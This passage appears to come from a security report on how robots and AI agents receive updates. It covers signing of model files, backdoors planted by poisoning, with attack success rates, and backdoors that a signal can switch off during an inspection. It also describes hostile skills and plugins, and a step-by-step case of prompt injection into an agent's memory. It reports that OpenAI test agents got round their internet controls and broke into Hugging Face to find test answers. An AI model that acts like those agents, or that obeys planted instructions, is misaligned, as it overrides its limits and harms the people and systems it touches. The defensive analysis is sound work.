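The researchers scored the flaws themselves on a standard severity scale, rating 30 of the 38 as critical or high. They found two of the exoskeleton flaws by reading the app's code and did not confirm them with a working attack. Another finding, a leak of an unrelated company's product data, appeared only once. They also partly inferred the danger to people. They warned that someone nearby might switch off the window-cleaning robot's suction while it was on a window, but did not report making one fall.

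The work took about 7 hours in total and would have taken roughly 3 with three agents working in parallel. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that human experts would have needed 33 hours, which makes the tool almost five times as fast. They acknowledge that their times are approximate and were not measured under controlled conditions. An outside human team also examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about 5 hours. At that rate, three robots would take 15 hours, about twice as long as the AI tool took, but this comparison is rough because the robots differ so much.

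The paper also concludes that anyone with access to current AI tools can now do this work. The experiment did not test that, because the people guiding the agent included specialists in robot security. Laflamme, who found UniBLEed, is a co-author. A fair test would give the same tool and robots to people without such experience. The targets were also easy. The paper describes their flaws as an absence of security consideration, so the results are little evidence of how the tool would perform against a well-protected robot.

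Most of the paper's authors have a commercial interest in its conclusion. Alias Robotics makes both CAI and a defensive product, the Robot Immune System, and the paper argues that such defensive products need to become AI-based. A European Union innovation programme partly funded the research through a project named after the Robot Immune System. Another co-author works for IOActive, which sells security assessments of robots and ends its article about the study, *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by inviting customers to get in touch. The basic failures they report are still credible, since independent researchers found similar ones in Unitree and Shark products.

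In 2017, IOActive found nearly 50 flaws, including open network services and unsigned firmware, in more than a dozen robots. None of the three robots it tested in 2026 had the basic protections it recommended in 2017. Some makers were therefore still selling robots with faults that had been publicly known for nine years, though two samples of different products can't establish an industry-wide trend.

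AI tools have improved since the study. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic showed its Claude models finding logic bugs, in which a program does the wrong thing without crashing. A missing ownership check is one such bug. Given only the code and no hints, the models found 11 of 21 known past bugs, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Older automated tools mostly look for crashes and tend to miss logic bugs, so makers now have a better way to find them before a robot goes on sale.

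Finding flaws faster only helps owners if manufacturers fix them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to contact all three companies before publishing, and Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". The team chose not to request official vulnerability numbers for the 38 flaws, arguing that the numbering system does little to get products fixed. As a result, owners who search official vulnerability lists for these robots may find nothing.

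### What an owner can do before a repair arrives

The right precaution depends on how an attacker gets in. For UniPwn, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect the robot only to an isolated Wi-Fi network. He added that doing this properly meant hacking one's own robot, which is beyond most owners. An isolated network limits what an intruder can reach from the robot, but it does not stop a stranger within Bluetooth range from taking over the robot.

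Isolation also did not protect Shark and Energize Lab customers, because the commands arrived through the maker's cloud service. They could only disconnect the robot from the internet and lose the features that depend on it. Disconnecting a robot can be difficult. The Hookii mower has its own mobile data connection, separate from the owner's Wi-Fi, and the researchers found no documented way for a user to switch it off.

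Companies that buy whole fleets have more influence. *Hacking Embodied AI*, an overview by the security company Recorded Future, recommends stricter purchasing requirements and a plan for continuing work if every robot has to go offline at once. With the maker's permission, a buyer could also repeat the test that exposed the Shark flaw by registering two robots to separate accounts and trying to control one from the other. The test would cost little compared with a fleet of several hundred robots, and a maker's refusal would be a reason to consider other suppliers.

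## Model files as updates

Even if a robot accepts commands only from its owner, someone who replaces its model's weights can change how it carries out those commands without touching its ordinary code. The update checks described earlier work on weights files as well as firmware, but they show only where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it since.

### How new weights reach a machine

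Robot makers rarely train a model from scratch. They more often download a general model from a public site such as Hugging Face, train it further on recordings of robots doing the intended tasks, and send the result to their fleets. This extra training is called fine-tuning, and the recordings, usually made while a person steers the robot, are called demonstrations.

Feng and colleagues treat wireless updates, cloud training and shared datasets as one layer of a robot's design, because they connect a whole fleet to the same models. If a maker trains these models on recordings from its customers' robots, a bad recording from one robot could affect every robot in the fleet.

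Owners of software agents have to fetch new weights themselves only if they run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Those who do are in much the same position as the robot maker.

A toy example shows how behaviour can change while the code stays the same. Suppose a robot's program sets its speed with this formula:

speed = 0.5 × distance to the nearest obstacle + w × sticker

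Here "sticker" is 1 when the camera sees a yellow sticker and 0 otherwise. If the weight w is 0, the robot approaches an obstacle 2 metres away at 1 metre per second, with or without a sticker. If somebody changes w to 1, the robot behaves as before until a sticker comes into view, and then it doubles its speed. An engineer reviewing the program would find the same formula in both cases.

In this example, the engineer could look up w, but a real model has billions of weights, and none has a label like "sticker". Comparing the old file with the new one doesn't help much either, since ordinary fine-tuning can change most of the weights.

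Some older model formats can contain ordinary code that runs when a program opens the file. Newer formats such as safetensors store only numbers and their labels. They remove the danger of hidden code, but the numbers can still produce harmful behaviour.

### What a model signature covers

A model usually comes as a folder containing its weights, settings and often a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process. Changing any of these files can change what the model does.

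In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of open-source software, published a format for signing the whole folder at once. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process that works like this:

1. The publisher's signing program computes a hash of each file in the folder. The publisher can include datasets as well.
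2. The program lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The recipient's program verifies the signature, hashes the files it received and compares the results with the list.

Publishers can sign with their own key, a certificate from their company, or Sigstore, a free service that lets them log in with an existing account instead of keeping a key secure for years. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that Sigstore issues a certificate tied to the signer's identity and records the signature in a public log. The recipient checks the identity, the log entry and the hashes.

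Recipients have to know whose signature to expect, because an attacker could replace the model and sign the replacement under another name, and that signature would still be valid. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check for a specific IBM email address. The format also accepts certificates that signers issue to themselves, so recipients need a trustworthy way to learn which certificate is the right one.

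When the format came out, it lacked the model's version and the sources of its training data, which Maruseac and colleagues listed among the details that OpenSSF still hoped to add. A signature without a version cannot prevent a rollback attack, so a robot maker should also put the model's hash in its normal update manifest, which has a sequence number.

Fine-tuning a model or compressing it to fit a robot's computer changes the weights, which breaks the original signature. The robot's maker should verify the downloaded model before training starts and then sign its own finished version. The robot will check only the maker's signature, so its owner depends on the maker having checked the original.

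### Who signs models now

Some large suppliers have adopted model signing. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in NGC, its public catalogue, and NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* applies the same format to add-ons for software agents. IBM signs Granite models but still calls the feature experimental and warns that changes may break compatibility. The tools are free. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of one, a signing program built with OpenSSF, NVIDIA and the AI security company HiddenLayer.

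OpenSSF argues that signing model files is especially important because the team that trains a general model is usually not the team that deploys it. But a signature protects the teams that deploy the model only if they check it. There seems to be no public figure for how many do, or for how many robots verify their model files separately from the rest of an update.

### Why a valid signature can hide a backdoor

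A backdoor in a model is trained-in behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a phrase or an object in view. If the backdoor is already in the weights when the publisher signs them, the signature covers it too, and the publisher may not know it is there. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding harmful examples to the training data (data poisoning) before the publisher trains and signs the model as usual.

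Reproducible builds, which can expose a sabotaged compiler, are less useful for model files. Training the same model twice usually gives slightly different weights, because the processors add numbers in a different order each time. Even if a second team reproduced the weights exactly, poisoned training data would put the same backdoor in both copies.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If the trigger appears by chance in one of every million scenes, a maker that tests its robot on 10,000 random scenes has about a 1% chance of seeing it. The attacker, however, can place the trigger in front of the robot.

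Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations tested how many documents an attacker needs to poison a language model (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights) on text that included poisoned documents. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the attacker had needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, the number would have risen from 250 to more than 5,000.

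This makes poisoning look more practical, because one person could publish 250 documents online. In the main experiments, however, the trigger only made the models produce gibberish. A backdoor that does something more complicated might need more examples, and the largest current models are much bigger than the ones in the study. The researchers also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the stage at which robot makers usually add their own data.

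### Tests on models that control robots

A backdoor that makes a robot complete a different task is harder to plant than one that produces gibberish. The robot has to approach the wrong object, grasp it, carry it and put it down, correcting its movements along the way.

*AttackVLA* (2025) tested two backdoored versions of a vision-language-action model on a physical Franka arm. The researchers trained one to put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish can and the other to put it on a plate. Over 200 trials, the attack succeeded 50% of the time on average, and the robot completed 60% of its normal tasks.

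A year later, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, got similar results on a physical arm with very little poisoned data. They first tested four models in simulation, poisoning 1% of the demonstrations. The attack was meant to make the robot ignore its instructions and place a trigger object on a plate whenever that object was present. It succeeded in 78.2% of cases on average, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier method at the same level of poisoning. The poisoned models' success rate on normal tasks was 3.8 percentage points below the published figures for clean models.

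The team then fine-tuned a model for a small AgileX arm. Each of four tasks had 200 normal demonstrations and two poisoned ones, and the trigger was an extra blue cup on the table. The researchers ran 20 trials per task in each condition:

| Task | Clean model completes it | Backdoored model completes it, no cup | Backdoored model does the attacker's task, cup present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto plate | 75% | 70% | 60% |
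| Apple into bowl | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Yellow cup into tray | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Longer task with apple, bowl and tray | 35% | 30% | 70% |
| All tasks | 62.5% | 60% | 57.5% |

Without the blue cup, the backdoored model completed its task in 48 of 80 trials and the clean model in 50, a difference no owner would notice. With the cup present, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its own in 72. An owner might blame those failures on ordinary unreliability, since the robot already fails more than a third of the time, but they would stand out on a commercial robot that almost never fails. The differences between the four tasks may be partly chance, since each per-task figure comes from only 20 trials.

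The attacker in this study had full access to the model and controlled the fine-tuning, as a dishonest contractor or employee might. Someone who could only slip a few demonstrations into a maker's dataset would have less control. The 15.5% result may better reflect that situation, because the earlier methods mixed poisoned and clean data in ordinary training. Huang, Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor still works in unfamiliar surroundings.

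Other experiments used much more poisoned data or easier measures of success. *State Backdoor* (2026) poisoned 10% of the data and counted the attack as successful whenever the robot failed its task. Making a robot fail is much easier than redirecting it. In one of the simulations by Huang, Chen and colleagues, an earlier method made the robot fail 94.2% of its tasks but completed the attacker's task only 35.6% of the time. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) usually poisoned 20% of the data and scored its attacks on 100 recorded camera frames, which show which movement a model would choose but not whether an arm would complete the task.

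### The state of backdoor detection

No known method can establish that a model is free of backdoors. The best published results are for language models, and mostly for backdoors that the researchers planted themselves.

In January 2024, Anthropic and its collaborators reported that standard safety training had failed to remove backdoors from their test models. Three months later, Anthropic showed that a simple detector could use the models' internal activity to detect when a backdoor was about to act. The detector scored a triggered case as more suspicious than an ordinary one over 99% of the time. Anthropic cautioned that backdoors planted in other ways might not show up as clearly in a model's internal activity.

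In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner that looks for backdoors in a model without knowing their triggers. Poisoned models tend to memorise some of their poisoned training examples, and the scanner extracts and tests these. It needs access to the weights, so the owner of an agent that uses a provider's model can't run it. The researchers tested it on language models, and it may not work on models that generate robot movements.

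For robots, the published evidence is less encouraging. Huang, Chen and colleagues tried to weaken their own backdoor in one simulated setting, where it had succeeded 86.4% of the time:

| Countermeasure | Attacker's success | Success on normal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| Short retraining on clean data | 77.4% | 94.6% |
| Retraining five times as long | 73.4% | 90.2% |
| Compressing the camera images | 75.2% | 92.4% |
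| Blurring the camera images | 72.6% | 91.0% |

All four countermeasures left at least 84% of the backdoor's original effect and made the robot worse at its normal work. They were fairly mild, though, and none was designed to find this backdoor. A maker that suspects a model has a backdoor would do better to return to an earlier model it trusts, or to retrain after removing the suspect data.

Another approach is to monitor the robot while it works. *TMT* (2026) proposes a detector meant to work on tasks it has not seen before, which matters because owners keep giving robots new ones. The paper's example attacks look very different from one another. A white patch makes the robot move away from the groceries it should be packing, a red dot makes the gripper open at the wrong moment, and a "toxic box" makes the robot pick up and carry the box instead of the groceries. A monitor that looks for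 odd movements might catch the opening gripper but miss the box, because the robot handles it smoothly.

*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* describes a backdoor that a separate signal can suppress. An attacker who could send that signal during an inspection might make a compromised robot look normal.

False alarms also limit what a monitor can do. If a robot makes 2,000 picks a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, it will stop the robot 20 times a day. Operators would probably soon switch the monitor off or ignore it.

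### The breach of Hugging Face

An attacker who alters a popular model on the site that distributes it could affect everyone who downloads it afterwards. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the largest such site, though they were not looking for models to alter.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Although no person had told them to attack another company, they then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. An internal research model did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

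Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible for the intrusion. The company had used AI to help detect the intrusion and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers.

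The two companies have said different amounts about whether the agents altered any hosted models:

- Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications that users host on the site. It also checked the software it publishes and found it clean. A later timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, was more definite. The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test, and no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected.
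- OpenAI (2026) accepted responsibility on July 21 but did not address the question in that statement or in its August summary. In its technical report, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had changed some of Hugging Face's private source code. Nobody merged that change into the main code or released it.

The agents found 14 exposed user credentials with write access to parts of the site, and they copied some private test data into a public dataset. An attacker with such a credential could replace any model the account controls, under the name of a publisher users trust. Neither company has reported that a model was replaced this way.

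*The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that experts disagreed about whether the agents had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey said they had done what they were asked to do, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do it. On either view, the agents were trying to get test answers, so their leaving the models alone is weak evidence that an intruder who wanted to change the models would have failed.

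Model signing would help against such an intruder, because a replaced file would fail the signature check as long as the publisher kept its signing key off the hosting site. A publisher that signs through Sigstore would also have to protect its login, since a thief could use it to sign the replacement. That signature would appear in Sigstore's public log, but someone would have to check the log to notice it. A robot maker can reduce its exposure further by keeping its own copy of each general model it has verified and tested, instead of downloading the model again for every new release.

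## Skills and plugins as updates to software agents

Most people who use a software agent change it by adding skills and plugins, often from publishers they know nothing about, and never replace the model themselves. Each addition changes what the agent does, so in practice it is an update, but few of the checks that protect firmware apply to it.

### What happens when an agent installs a skill

A skill is a folder whose main file explains in plain language when and how to use the skill. The folder may also hold scripts and a list of other software they need. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, the largest public skill registry. Only 44.3% contained code, and the rest relied entirely on written instructions. A plugin usually bundles skills with connections to outside tools.

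Suppose an office worker installs a skill that checks expense claims. It would typically work like this:

1. The agent keeps a short description of the skill in view, so that it knows when the skill is relevant.
2. When the worker asks about a claim, the model reads the full instructions.
3. If the instructions call for a script, the model writes the command that starts it, using details from the worker's request or from the claim.
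4. The script runs on the worker's computer, and the model reads its output before deciding what to do next.

The script runs with the worker's own permissions, so if the worker can open the payroll folder, the script can too. A phone app has to ask before it uses the camera, but a skill usually gets the same access as the agent. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a hostile skill can therefore act through any account the agent is logged in to.

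In February 2026, according to the security company Snyk, anyone with an instruction file and a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on the ClawHub registry. The registry had no code signing, no security review and, by default, no sandbox to limit what a skill could reach. ClawHub has since added automated scans.

A skill can also change after installation. The agent may fetch a newer copy, and the security company ESET warns that such silent updates can suddenly make a harmless skill malicious. The packages a skill needs can change too, because the computer may install the newest version of any package the author lists without a version number. A skill can also tell the agent to read a web page, which the page's owner can rewrite at any time.

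### The AIR experiment

AIR, a company that sells security products for agents, tested what happens when such a page changes. In June, Constantin (2026) reported the test in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. AIR wrote a skill that contained no malicious code but directed agents to an outside page, got it into a popular marketplace, and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. Every scanner AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe. AIR then changed the page to give agents new instructions, which were harmless by design and collected only the user's email address.

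AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. This is the company's own figure, and AIR benefits if buyers worry about skills. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, retraced the experiment through its GitHub records, including the submission and its review, and marked which claims came only from AIR. These records can confirm that a reviewer accepted the skill, but not how many agents followed the new instructions. AIR later wrote that it had "seized control" of the agents, which is strong wording for an experiment that collected email addresses.

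The scanners' results were correct for the file they examined. Nobody had checked the page, and no check at that time could have covered what AIR wrote there later. A firmware manifest avoids this problem because it contains the hash of everything the device will install. A skill's author could avoid it too by putting all the instructions inside the package.

Outside content can also change without the skill's author planning it. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* that the security company Manifold Security had found 349 skills containing placeholder web addresses that led to scam sites. The same addresses appeared in about 359,000 files on GitHub, so most people who copied them were probably not writing skills.

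### Plugin4Shell

The usual protection against later changes is pinning. A marketplace reviews one exact snapshot of a plugin and records its hash, and agents should then install only that snapshot. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* described a flaw in how four widely used coding agents did this. The agents requested the approved snapshot but didn't check that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's source repository could make them install different code without any click from the user.

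The missing step is the hash check that RFC 9124 describes for firmware. The repair was correspondingly small: one comparison after the download, with the agent stopping if the result does not match. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, listed the makers' responses as of September 21:

| Agent | Maker | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
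| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | No fix released |
| Gemini CLI | Google | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product |

According to AIR, a marketplace cannot fully solve the problem, because the faulty step happens inside the agent. Owners therefore have to update the agent itself.

AIR says that the flaw affected millions of agents, but that figure is based on how many people use the four products, not how many an attacker reached. An attacker would first need control of a plugin that the victim had installed, either as its author or by taking over the author's repository. AIR claims that such takeovers are practical, citing 925 hijacked skills in use on 134,000 agents. The company sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and it says in its announcement that customers of both were safe. The fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are better evidence that the flaw was real than any of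 these numbers.

### Skills that turned hostile in use

Criminals were already using the same tactic of changing a skill after people trusted it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign on skills.sh, a skill registry run by the software company Vercel. In early July 2026, someone copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a nearly identical name. The copies were harmless at first, and people began installing them on July 5.

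On July 11 the attacker altered an installation guide that the skills referred to. Agents that followed the guide would run a program that stole passwords and access keys. The skills' main files still described ordinary tasks, so a reviewer who read only those would have found nothing wrong. The skills trended on the site through July. Zenity Labs found them on August 1, and Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of its report. Copies may remain on users' computers and in other collections.

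The site's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs. That total covers several related skills and can count one user many times, so nobody knows how many people lost credentials.

The same attacker also published two hostile packages on PyPI, the Python package collection. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other in under one, while the hostile skills stayed up for 22 days. Part of the difference is probably that security companies have monitored PyPI for years. The form of the attack may explain more of it, because the Python packages contained the malicious program while the skills contained only written directions for fetching it. Li and colleagues found that instruction files on ClawHub held at least 6.6 times as many risky installation commands as the skills' installer scripts. A scanner that examines only the installers would miss most of these commands.

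It is hard to estimate how common hostile skills are. *Technical Report* (2026) found 76 confirmed malicious payloads in 3,984 skills from major marketplaces, or about 1.9%. Unit 42 cites a much higher estimate from the security company Bitdefender, which found that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were hostile. The two figures cover different skills and different periods.

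The largest collection comes from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google. By February, VirusTotal (2026) had analysed just over 3,000 OpenClaw skills, using a language model to summarise what each skill does regardless of what its description claims. By October it had analysed 35,878 submitted skills, and VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reported that some of the malicious ones hide instructions from reviewers, who therefore approve only the part they saw. Submitted skills are not a random sample, so this collection can't show how common hostile skills are either.

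Honest developers also release skills with security flaws. Li and colleagues could check the listed software dependencies of only 3,188 ClawHub skills, and about half relied on a version with a publicly known flaw. In 78.3% of those cases, the flaw was already public when the developer released the skill. However, an agent's input could reach the flawed code in only 3.0% of the affected skills, so the risk is smaller than these figures suggest. Mistakes in the developers' own code were rarer but more dangerous. The researchers confirmed 315 skills in which input from the agent could run as a command, and they successfully exploited 21 of the 22 such flaws they tested in a sandbox.

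### The poisoned Microsoft releases

An attacker can also reach agents through the software used to build them. On November 17, 2026, two hostile versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building agents, appeared on PyPI under its official name. According to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), the first appeared at 20:35 UTC and the second 33 minutes later, and both were gone by about 21:30. They stole credentials, mainly for Microsoft's cloud services. The theft began whenever Python started in the affected installation, even if the developer never used the framework.

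The package averages about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 220 in 55 minutes. The attacker sent the stolen data to a free web service that had captured at most 50 requests. This limits the number of victims, but a single request could contain working passwords for a whole company's systems.

Microsoft's public source code had no release matching the first hostile version, and the upload lacked a file that genuine releases include. Read concluded that someone may have built that version outside the normal process and uploaded it directly. Five days later, Microsoft had still not explained what happened, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026). If the attacker did bypass the normal process, the case resembles the rogue Cline release in February. Requiring computers to install only versions with a valid record from the project's own build system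 could have blocked both.

### Harm split across several skills

All the checks described so far examine one package at a time. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies harm that appears only when several skills work together. In one example, three skills help a doctor review prescriptions. One plays down a drug the patient has recently stopped taking, another lowers the severity of warnings about that drug, and the third leaves minor warnings out of the summary. Each change has a plausible medical reason, but together they can hide a dangerous drug interaction from the doctor.

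The researchers built 213 such cases from real ClawHub skills, about three per case, and ran them on three agent systems with eight models. The harm occurred in 89.4% of runs on average, ranging from 76.5% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% with Qwen 3 72B. The choice of agent system made much less difference than the choice of model. These rates would be lower for untested attempts, because the researchers kept only cases that had already worked. When they undid one of the changes in sets of three, the harm occurred in 13% to 18% of runs.

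Scanners were little help:

| What the scanners examined | Unaltered skills approved | Altered skills approved |
|---|---|---|
| One skill at a time | 91–97% | 87–94% |
| All the skills in a case together | 83–88% | 82–83% |

The scanners approved almost as many altered sets of skills as unaltered ones, even when they examined the skills together. Zhu and colleagues then had a model summarise what each skill does, work out what the skills would do in combination, and imagine a situation in which the result would be unsafe. This more specific method cut the approval rate by more than 30 percentage points when the harm built up from one skill to the next, but it helped less with other patterns.

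All the tests ran in sandboxes, and it is unclear how often one attacker would control several skills on the same agent. A publisher that bundles skills would gain that control with a single installation.

### What Agent Plugins 1.0 requires

Such bundles now have a common format. In August 2026, GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced a standard that the company had published with Amazon's cloud division, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel. Google joined as a core maintainer. Authors can package a plugin once and use it in any compatible agent. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins* lists ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot among the products that supported the standard at launch.

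The Agent Plugins specification requires each plugin to have a manifest, but the manifest is much simpler than one for firmware. It must state only the plugin's name and the version of the standard it follows. The plugin's own version number is optional. Agents must reject a plugin if a required entry is missing or invalid, and they must not open packaged files that lead outside the plugin's folder. Connections to tools on other computers must be encrypted, and authors must not put passwords in the plugin's settings.

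The specification requires no signature or content hash and sets no rules on rollback, expiry or permissions. Its folder rule does not restrict what a plugin's programs can do once they start. These omissions were deliberate, to keep the format small. Vercel explains that the standard leaves installation, distribution and policy to each agent's maker. Crosley warns in *Agent Plugins 1.0* that a portable format also lets a poisoned skill reach more kinds of agent.

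Publishers can add stronger checks themselves, as NVIDIA does by signing its skills. Apache Magpie, an open-source project, treats its signed source release as the official version and its marketplace entries as a convenience.

### Agent packages compared with embedded updates

The middle column of this table describes what the standards for embedded updates provide. Many robots on sale fall short of it.

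| Protection | Embedded update standards | Skills and plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The device rejects a manifest without a valid signature | Not required by Agent Plugins 1.0; some publishers sign anyway |
| Exact content check | The device compares the file's hash with the signed manifest | Some marketplaces pin a snapshot, but the pin does not cover outside web pages |
| Rollback protection | The device rejects a lower sequence number | Version numbers are optional, and agents need not refuse an older one |
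| Expiry | Optional in RFC 9124, required in The Update Framework | None in Agent Plugins 1.0 |
| Limited permissions | The device can limit which parts each signer may change | A skill usually gets everything the agent can reach |
| Recovery | A second copy or a recovery program restores working software | A registry can remove a listing, but installed copies may remain |

Most of these gaps exist because the engineering has not been done. Signatures, hashes, sequence numbers and expiry dates work on a text file as they do on firmware, and nothing about AI prevents a marketplace from requiring them. A registry could also publish a signed list of withdrawn skills for agents to check each day, which would deal with copies that remain installed after the registry removes a skill.

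Under Agent Plugins 1.0, an agent must keep a plugin's data folder when it installs a new version of the plugin, and that folder can hold additional software. An owner who replaces a hostile version with a clean one should therefore also delete the data folder.

An agent's maker can limit a skill's permissions by running its scripts in a sandbox and blocking their access to the network or private files. Written instructions are harder to confine because the model receives them together with the user's request and the text of other skills. If a skill for formatting reports includes an instruction to email a file, an agent that follows it sends the email with its own mail tool, which it may need for other work.

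The remaining gap exists because skills contain instructions in plain language. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) explains that signatures and records of origin can verify a skill package but cannot judge what its instructions mean or how a model will interpret them. A signature doesn't prove that firmware is safe either, but engineers can test firmware on the processor that will run it, and the processor follows the same instructions in the same way each time. The effect of a skill's instructions depends on the model that processes them and on the rest of its context. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the same altered skills succeeded at quite different rates on different models. A skill that was safe when tested could therefore behave differently after the provider replaces the model, even if the skill's text stays the same.

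Better models may review skills more accurately, but whether an instruction is harmful can depend on the company using it. For example, an instruction to send every invoice to an outside accountant is normal if the company hired that accountant, but a scanner can't determine this from the skill alone.

### What owners can do

Trail of Bits tested several skill scanners and concluded in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) that none can reliably detect malicious content. It advised organisations to choose where their skills come from, pin versions and control who can update the skills. A company could, for example, keep its own small collection of approved skills and let agents install nothing else.

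Delaying ordinary updates, as a fleet operator might, also helps with agent software. A company that waited one day would have avoided the hostile Agent Framework releases and the rogue Cline release, which were all gone within hours. A day's delay would not have helped against the copied Paperclip skills, which stayed hostile for three weeks, but a company could have avoided those by checking that the publisher was really Paperclip.

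Owners can also limit what an agent can reach. The office worker's agent could run under a separate account that can open expense claims but not the payroll folder. If the skill later became hostile, it could still leak or misjudge the claims, but it could not read anyone's salary.

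## Instructions hidden in what an agent reads, sees or remembers

An agent with no skills installed can still follow instructions from strangers, because it reads emails, web pages and files that other people wrote. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in this material without changing the agent's code or weights, so every check described so far, from the update signature to remote attestation, would still pass.

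### Why a model has no signature check for its input

A language model receives the operator's standing rules, the user's request, web pages and tool outputs as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The software around the model adds markers to show where each part starts, but these markers are tokens too. During training, the model learns to give the user's request more weight than a sentence on a web page, but unusual wording can defeat this learned tendency.

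No calculation can identify hostile instructions with the clear yes or no of a signature check, because the same words can be an instruction in one place and information in another. "Send the report to Anna by Friday" is a command if the user types it, but information about somebody's deadline if it appears in an email the user wants summarised. Verifying the sender isn't enough, since the user may want the agent to act on some of a colleague's requests and only report the others.

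Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and poorly written programs ran them. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix, because a model has no internal boundary between commands and data.

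Models that take in speech and images have the same weakness with those inputs. They convert sound and camera images into the same kind of internal sequence, so the words on a poster can end up beside the owner's request.

### From one document to a later session

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise a supplier's brochure. Someone has hidden a sentence in it claiming that the worker wants copies of all outgoing invoices sent to an outside address. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, give a similar example. The attack could run like this:

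1. The agent's software adds the brochure's text to the model's input, after the worker's request.
2. The model writes the summary. Because the hidden sentence looks like a lasting preference, it also saves a note that the worker wants invoices copied to that address.
3. The session ends. The brochure is no longer in the model's input, but the note stays in persistent memory.
4. Two weeks later, the worker asks the agent to send an invoice. The memory system searches for related notes, finds this one and joins it to the request.
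5. The agent sends the invoice to the customer and a copy to the attacker. It may then save a record of what it did, which looks like further evidence of the preference.

The second step causes most of the harm because it turns a stranger's claim in a brochure into a note about the worker's own wishes, often with no record of where it came from. A model that correctly gives its user's wishes more weight than a brochure may then obey the attacker, because the attacker's sentence now looks like one of those wishes.

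### Laboratory tests of planted memories

The memory tests by Xie and colleagues left out the leading American models. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested several that were current in spring 2026. They created 700 cases by combining ordinary documents, such as news articles, legal filings and patents, with false memories for the models to store. The simulated attacker controlled only the document and could not see the user's memory or later conversations. An AI model refined the hostile wording by trial and error until it worked across many documents.

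For the later stages, the researchers put the false memories into the store themselves, among genuine ones, so that they could also test models that rarely saved them. These are the results for false memories meant to change an agent's actions, when the later request was on a related subject:

| Model | Saved the false memory | Memory retrieved later | Acted on it, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
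| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

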